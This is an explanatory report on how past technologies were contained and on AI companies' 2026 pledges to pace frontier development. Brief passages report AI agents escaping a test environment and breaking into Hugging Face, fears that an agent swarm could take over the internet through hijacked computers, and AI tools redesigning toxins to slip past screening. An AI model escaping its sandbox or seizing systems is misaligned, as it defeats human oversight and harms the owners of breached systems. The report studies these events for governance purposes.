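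Many American officials saw little need for a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. The two countries' combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, and that success would have taken very different circumstances, such as rough military parity, which would have let both sides give up the same things. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Even so, the case fits the models of an AI race, in which the follower has the most to lose from a freeze. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI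 from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that a rival will never see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

### Slowing the spread of the bomb

On 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that without a ban on nuclear tests there might be 10 nuclear-armed countries by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy’s news conference this evening*. Four countries had nuclear weapons at the time. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

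The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 usually gets most of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian nuclear material does not go missing. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. In 1946, only the United States had nuclear weapons to give up.

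Countries with dangerous neighbours are the most tempted to cheat on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and several did. Iraq ran a secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea joined, cheated and then withdrew in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. But South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea, Brazil and Argentina all abandoned work that might have led to a bomb.

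It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused. Kennedy's forecast assumed no test ban, and three of the four nuclear powers agreed on a partial one that August. American protection also gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea a reason to do without bombs, and Washington put heavy pressure on allies that wavered. But the treaty at least made a secret bomb programme a violation rather than a sovereign choice, and gave inspectors a right to look for one.

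That system is now under strain. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer monitor them continuously. In May 2026 the treaty's members failed, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a final document.

### The end of New START

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not limit how many nuclear weapons the countries allowed to have them can hold. The United States and Russia relied on agreements with each other to set those limits. The last of these, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would respect the limits.

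New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, which left the United States and Russia without a mutual limit for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ, Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and by August the two governments were not discussing one at all.

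In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Russian state media carried more hopeful news in November, reporting that the American ambassador to NATO had said a treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible (РИА Новости, 2026, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*) and that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). These statements do not limit weapons or provide for inspections.

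SIPRI estimates that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads worldwide in January 2026, down from a peak of roughly 70,000 in the 1980s, and it expects the number to start rising again. Arms control between Washington and Moscow worked for decades even though they were bitter enemies, but it lapsed while both governments still agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war.

### Germs and poison gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It now has 190 members but has never had inspectors. The United States gave up its own programme in 1969, partly because its commanders saw little use for weapons that act slowly and might infect their own troops.

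The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them for an apparently civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but had no proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

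Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If their superiors really believed this, the convention failed because of a trust dilemma, in which neither side could see whether the other had kept its word. Diplomats spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. Talks in 2025 on strengthening the convention again ended in procedural deadlock (SIPRI 2026).

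The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a much better record. It created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which visits ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites. Members also restrict trade in the most sensitive chemicals with countries that have not joined. By 2023, members had destroyed every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes, while inspectors watched.

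That achievement is a little less impressive than the tonnage makes it seem, because gas does little against an army with masks and protective suits and is more useful against people who have neither. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and by 2016 inspectors thought they had seen its whole programme eliminated. OPCW investigators later established that Syria had broken the convention and used chemical weapons repeatedly since 2014. A new Syrian government promised in 2025 to help dismantle what was left. The OPCW also confirmed that year that a riot-control agent was present on battlefields in Ukraine. Inspectors are evidently much better at watching a government destroy the weapons it has declared than at finding the ones it has hidden.

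### Saving the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. It is the clearest success among these cases and the only treaty among them that restricted a large and profitable civilian industry. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. The treaty first required a cut of only about half, but governments soon tightened it to a complete phase-out, and the world has now eliminated nearly 99% of the chemicals it covers.

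A country that stayed outside the protocol could in principle have benefited from other countries' protection of the ozone layer while selling cheap CFCs. The protocol's trade measures removed most of that advantage. Members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later had to stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Once most of the large markets had joined, staying out meant losing customers and suppliers, so a country's best choice was to join if the others did. Poorer countries also got an extra ten years to comply and a fund to pay for new equipment. China and India joined after the fund was set up.

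Substitutes made restricting CFCs affordable. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had resisted regulation for years. But it knew how to make replacements, which cost more and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. By 1988 it had decided to leave the CFC business. A large firm with a substitute ready can benefit from a ban, even one that threatens its many smaller rivals.

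Governments report their own CFC production and trade. Those reports alone would be weak evidence, but CFCs, unlike most technologies, leave a trace in the air that anyone can measure from another continent. In 2018 American scientists found that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were illegally using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell within a couple of years.

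### Restraint among biologists

Biologists have sometimes limited their own research without a treaty. In 1974, when researchers had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the danger of each experiment. The US government made these precautions a condition of research funding in 1976, and later relaxed them when the feared accidents did not occur.

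People often cite Asilomar as a precedent for AI, but its circumstances made restraint unusually easy. Most of the people who could do the experiments knew each other and depended on public grants. A genetic engineering industry hardly existed yet, so a delay of some months did little harm to careers and almost none to shareholders. The participants also left biological weapons off the agenda, at a time when the Soviet programme was expanding.

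Gene editing of human embryos was another test of this kind of restraint, and the technique was already cheap. In 2015 an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. He stood to gain fame, and the only real check was ethical review, which he evaded with forged documents. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

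The episode shows that one ambitious scientist can break a norm of this kind, but nobody rushed to follow him. Most countries with rules on pregnancies from edited embryos forbid them, and parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have embryos tested instead. Commercial interest may now be growing. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to develop embryo editing.

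Screening DNA orders controls suppliers instead of researchers. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. A group of leading suppliers has done this voluntarily since 2009. But screening costs money, and a company that skips it can offer lower prices and faster delivery. In a test that Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to work.

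The United States was about to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered a replacement for those rules within 90 days, but missed the deadline. Its AI plan of July 2025 again called for mandatory screening for federally funded institutions. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening mandatory in the European Union, and in early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require it of suppliers in the United States. After some fifteen years of voluntary screening, governments on both sides of the Atlantic had concluded that it should be required by law, but had not yet passed the laws to do so.

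Mirror life is a rarer case because scientists have asked for restraint before anyone can build it. Many of the molecules in living cells can exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, but life uses only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The group called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria and on funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

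The technology was probably at least a decade away. In 2025, discussions turned to which research should be off limits, because some steps towards a mirror cell would also help to produce useful drugs, such as building a mirror version of the machinery that makes proteins. When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reset its Doomsday Clock in January 2026, it listed mirror life among the threats and noted that the world still had no plan to deal with it. The appeal has a good chance of holding for now, since chemists can make individual mirror molecules without a living mirror organism, and nobody is earning money from the organism.

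### What the successes have in common

Five conditions recur in these cases: few producers, facilities that outsiders can see, weak commercial demand, an acceptable substitute, and sponsorship by the great powers.

| Case | Few producers | Visible activity | Weak commercial demand | Substitute | Great-power sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | One side only | Never adopted |
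| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for bombs | Allies' protection | Both superpowers | Slow spread |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes | Other weapons | Yes, but one cheated | Vast secret violation |
| Chemical weapons | No | Partly | Yes | Other weapons | Yes | Declared stocks destroyed, some use |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, in the air | No | Yes | Yes | Almost complete phase-out |
| Embryo editing | No | No | Yes, until recently | Embryo testing | Not needed so far | One known violator |

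No single condition guarantees success. The ban on biological weapons failed even though demand for them was weak, while the ban on CFCs succeeded despite strong demand. In the more successful cases, most parties could comply without giving up much that they badly wanted, and others could detect violations. By contrast, the Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to forgo atomic weapons while the United States still had them.

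Six cases are too few to prove this, and they are not a fair sample. People remember successes such as the Montreal Protocol and forget the bans that achieved nothing. In 1899 several European powers agreed at The Hague not to fire poison gas shells, and by 1915 their armies were using gas against each other. The same conference also banned dropping bombs from balloons. Restraint can also break down after it seems to have succeeded. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland left the treaty against anti-personnel mines in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia. SIPRI observes that many states now value military advantage over arms control.

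The record is also biased in the other direction, because governments seldom announce that they have dropped a weapons project. So we can't use the record to estimate the odds of containing a technology. But it does show that containment is possible, and it gives some idea of what makes it easier.

### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI has few producers today, which makes it easier to contain, but this may not last. Enriching uranium is still difficult eighty years after Hiroshima, whereas Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect better algorithms to eventually make ASI possible on widely available hardware. Groves's mistake about Soviet uranium also shows the risk of relying on a bottleneck.

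AI scores in the middle on visibility. The largest data centres are as conspicuous as nuclear plants, but satellite images can't show what the chips inside are doing. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. In this respect it resembles biology, where the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. But a small laboratory can do dangerous work with germs, while training a frontier model still requires an industrial site.

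The strongest argument against containment is commercial demand. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, when its economic value was unclear, whereas private companies are developing AI and businesses around the world already use it. Optimists can reply that CFCs were also widely used when states restricted them, and that a rule need not cover most AI. Nobody yet depends on superintelligence the way people depended on refrigerators. But companies are working toward it through a series of profitable products, so a limit would restrict some of those products long before the dangerous system existed.

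Ordinary customers have better substitutes for more powerful AI than governments and frontier developers do. A hospital or a translation agency might do very well with specialized systems or with models at today's level, and proposals to forgo general superintelligence, such as Aguirre's, rely on that. But a military or a company trying to automate its research wants greater ability for its own sake, so a weaker model is no replacement. The substitutes for CFCs, by contrast, cooled food just as well as the originals. DuPont also had a safer product that would earn more if governments banned the dangerous one, and no leading AI company is in that position.

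The remaining condition, a great-power sponsor, would mean both the United States and China. Zaidi and Dafoe give a reason for pessimism. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, so it can accept a limit. They see no comparable point at which more capable AI stops being useful. But they also think today's great powers know more about each other, and have less directly opposed interests, than Truman's America and Stalin's Soviet Union did. The Cold War superpowers needed more than twenty years, and a near-disaster over Cuba, to reach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

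Fear helped in several of these cases, but AI arouses it less easily. Negotiators in 1946 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years before the Montreal Protocol. The risk of losing control of AI can seem theoretical or even fantastic, although the agent incidents of 2026 have made it seem less so. The appeal against mirror life shows that experts can act on theory alone, but no large industry opposed them. A shock could make governments consider proposals that now look extreme, as the bomb did in 1945. They would need to have a workable agreement ready, because the opportunity could pass quickly. By mid-1946, the American government had already given up hope of reaching one on the bomb.

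## Can AI companies hold back while they compete?

A company that delays a model to make it safer bears all the losses from the delay, but everyone shares the benefit, including rivals that did not wait. The company loses revenue, because many business customers can quickly switch to a better model. It may also lose investors, who fund each round of training expecting the company to stay near the front, and researchers, who want to work on the best models. Meanwhile, it pays the same for rented chips whether or not they are training anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the people building American AI increasingly agreed that the world might soon need a slowdown, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

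A stock market listing adds to the pressure. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, and within two weeks they had dipped below the offer price of $83. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model, and the shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The rise suggests that investors will tolerate a little caution, but this was an easy test because the delay has not yet lost the company any customers. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors give up revenue for a public purpose such as safety. But directors can't stop customers from leaving or investors from selling.

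Amodei believes that competition can also reward care. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives that problem more weight. He objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to a safety standard he considers far too low. The recruiting effect is probably real for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a risk report, but it is likely to be much weaker for delays, because a rival gains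 by not copying them.

### What the companies promised in writing

Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety policies that name dangerous capabilities, describe how the company tests for them, and list the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". The first version, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

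The second version, from October 2024, kept the commitment but added a footnote about competitors. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to admit this publicly and press the US government to regulate.

The third version of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. An appendix still requires Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" when it is ahead, until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or until it no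 longer has a lead. The clause would therefore require a delay of at most two months if Anthropic were two months ahead, and may require none if competitors were level with it. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is. It had revised the policy four more times by July.

The other two leading developers have similar clauses. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". But it must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. The company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

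These clauses make sense in a trust dilemma, and they would encourage restraint if rivals could see how careful each company was. As written, though, OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival but has no provision for raising them in response to a careful one. When several companies have such clauses, one reckless competitor can give them all a reason to relax their safeguards.

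In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including these three, had made several governments a firmer promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, and no government can penalize a company for changing them.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

By 2026, AI was doing a growing share of AI development. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. A useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories, with rules on what would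 start and end it and who would oversee it.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

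On the first day, 1,134 people signed the statement, 267 of them anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total later passed 1,300 and included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces an early estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, and notes that xAI was missing.

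The statement does not call for a pause, or even for a slower pace now. It also does not propose a speed, name a body to set one, or commit the signatories' employers to anything. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that the statement does not call for a pause. Mowshowitz thinks these omissions were deliberate and wise, because people who disagreed about the danger could all support having the option. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, called the wording soft-pedalling. He argued that the "security measures" and "oversight" it mentions would be useless once AI began improving itself in earnest.

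### OpenAI stops some of its training

Shortly before the statement appeared, news broke that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training while it investigated incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. But both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap, days earlier.

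The episode shows that a company will stop some work after a serious failure, even under competitive pressure. But OpenAI alone decided which work to stop and when to resume it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach, but that is different from confirming that training has stopped.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement and called for a slower pace now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

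He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of agents. Current models offer plenty to study, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
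2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. (The United States and China have since opened a dialogue on AI, but have not agreed to slow it.)

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments, so the essay did not require Anthropic to slow down.

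### Letting outsiders in

The first step matters most for any later agreement, because a company's own reports can mislead even when every sentence in them is true. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, comparing them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders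 would probably not have learned either fact without the arrangement. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so the public has to trust METR for much of the finding.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Unlike bank examiners, who have the legal power to order changes, these evaluators can only describe what they find, and they depend on the companies for access.

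### A 14-day wait and a six-week delay

In October Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei gave the first figures in his second essay, on 30 November. Whenever Anthropic finishes a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. He calls this an experiment and says the wait may get longer. He also proposes a federal law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days at first, a period an agency could lengthen substantially.

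Suppose a company trains such a model every 90 days. A 14-day wait would keep each new model out of capability research for about 16% of that time. A 60-day wait would keep it out for two-thirds of that time, and a 90-day wait would prevent it from helping to build its immediate successor. Older models could still help during the wait. The 14-day wait would do little to slow the process, but it would give staff time to examine a model before it helps build the next one.

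Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by then. He said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half the lead if the nearest rival is three months behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had attributed Gemini's recent progress to AI's help in building its successors.

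Many of those who most wanted a slowdown were disappointed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point of no return. A 14-day wait for each generation would then gain humanity 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is necessary.

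Others asked whether the delay was real. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining a set of models and need its chips for the later stages anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose a sham. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to find out, but the public has never seen the original schedule.

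### Withholding a discovery together

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and the statement withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Both companies will move their own systems to newer, stronger standards in the first half of 2027.

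Competitors can evidently cooperate on a dangerous capability when the danger is plain. But holding back required unusually little sacrifice in this case. The companies gave up some scientific credit but no product, and publishing could have endangered their own systems and customers. The secret may also be short-lived, because if two companies found such weaknesses independently, a third with equally capable models may well find them.

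The commitments of 2026 differ a good deal in what they bind and in who could notice a breach:

| Commitment | What it binds | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic, until it revises the policy | Staff, who can report breaches, and evaluators |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody | There is nothing to check |
| OpenAI's summer pause | The parts of its development that OpenAI chose | OpenAI |
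| Embedded evaluators | Access to Anthropic and OpenAI on agreed terms | The evaluators, subject to redactions |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic's use of its newest model in capability research | METR's staff at Anthropic, in principle |
| Six-week delay | The start of Anthropic's next pretraining run | METR's staff at Anthropic, in principle |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Every frontier company, if Congress enacts it | A government agency |
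| Withheld cryptographic methods | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company, for itself |

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some sceptics suspect that AI companies warn of danger so that they can help write rules that keep competitors out, a form of regulatory capture. If the government believes that only a few large firms can handle such a dangerous technology, it might shut out everyone else. Other sceptics suspect that the warnings are meant to advertise how powerful the product is.

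In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, in many cases before the industry existed. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere. But sincere people can still propose rules that happen to benefit them, so the proposals need checking one by one.

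The results are mixed. Amodei says California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act spare small developers because they apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that such cut-offs free them from compliance costs. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than no bill. In November, however, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection from regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. Congress has so far passed none of the bills before it.

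The related complaint that slowing down protects the leaders' position is stronger. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to an analysis on a Fudan University website, Anthropic's June proposal for a pause is part of a broader strategy that includes defence work and policy advocacy. But the effect depends on the rule. A freeze on everyone's progress would keep the leaders ahead, while a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would burden the leaders most.

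In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI start-up, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that companies can afford costly precautions only if they have a lead and some market power. This agrees with the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a leader with no close rival can be careful. But a lead doesn't guarantee caution, because the company could use it to go faster instead.

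### Could a company simply stop?

If a company believes its product might kill everyone, the obvious advice is to stop making it. Campaigners call this SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone who helps build such a product needs a very good reason to continue.

Alexander opposes making this the movement's strategy. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves (Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). If both fail, he wants those companies to get as far ahead as they can and spend the lead on safety. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the plan of people who openly want to dominate the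 field. Both groups consider powerful AI dangerous but trust themselves with it, so they hurry to build it first.

One LessWrong commenter put numbers on the case for staying in the race. Suppose that things go well 80% of the time if your company builds powerful AI, and 60% of the time if another one does. These numbers favor staying, but the comparison assumes that you would win if you stayed and that no other company would follow if you quit. If you would win only half the time, staying gives a 70% chance of success. Suppose also that a general pause would raise the chance to 95%. Quitting is then the better choice if it has more than about a 29% chance of bringing about that pause. If you were certain to win, the threshold would be about 57%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and people who work at a leading company have strong reasons to overestimate both its carefulness and its chances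 of winning.

A company can also stop temporarily. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one laboratory halt its frontier training on terms it defines itself, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others do not follow. In that case it would lose some months of its lead, but its existing models would keep earning money in the meantime. Irving also disputes that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do. Such a promise obliges them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which companies are bad at. His own plan faces a similar difficulty later, because a company under pressure from investors may conclude too soon that nobody is following. Still, the plan would test whether the race is a trust dilemma, and a leading company could probably absorb the lost time.

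### What competition law allows

In a joint pause, no company would have to go first, but competition law is an obstacle. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, but a request from legislators does not make such an agreement legal. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", said that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues, and Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging".

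In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals plainly agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its possible benefits. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so an association could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition was harmful.

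European law prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. That agreement harmed public health, while an AI slowdown would aim to protect people, and European law can exempt agreements whose benefits reach consumers. But an exempt agreement must also improve production or promote progress, which would be hard to show for a pact meant to slow progress.

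Each company may still stop on its own, and companies may lobby together for a law, as they did by endorsing the July statement. Sharing safety tests and warnings about threats carries less legal risk than sharing a timetable. A company that publicly offers to stop if a named rival does could face legal trouble, because American regulators have sometimes treated such offers as invitations to collude.

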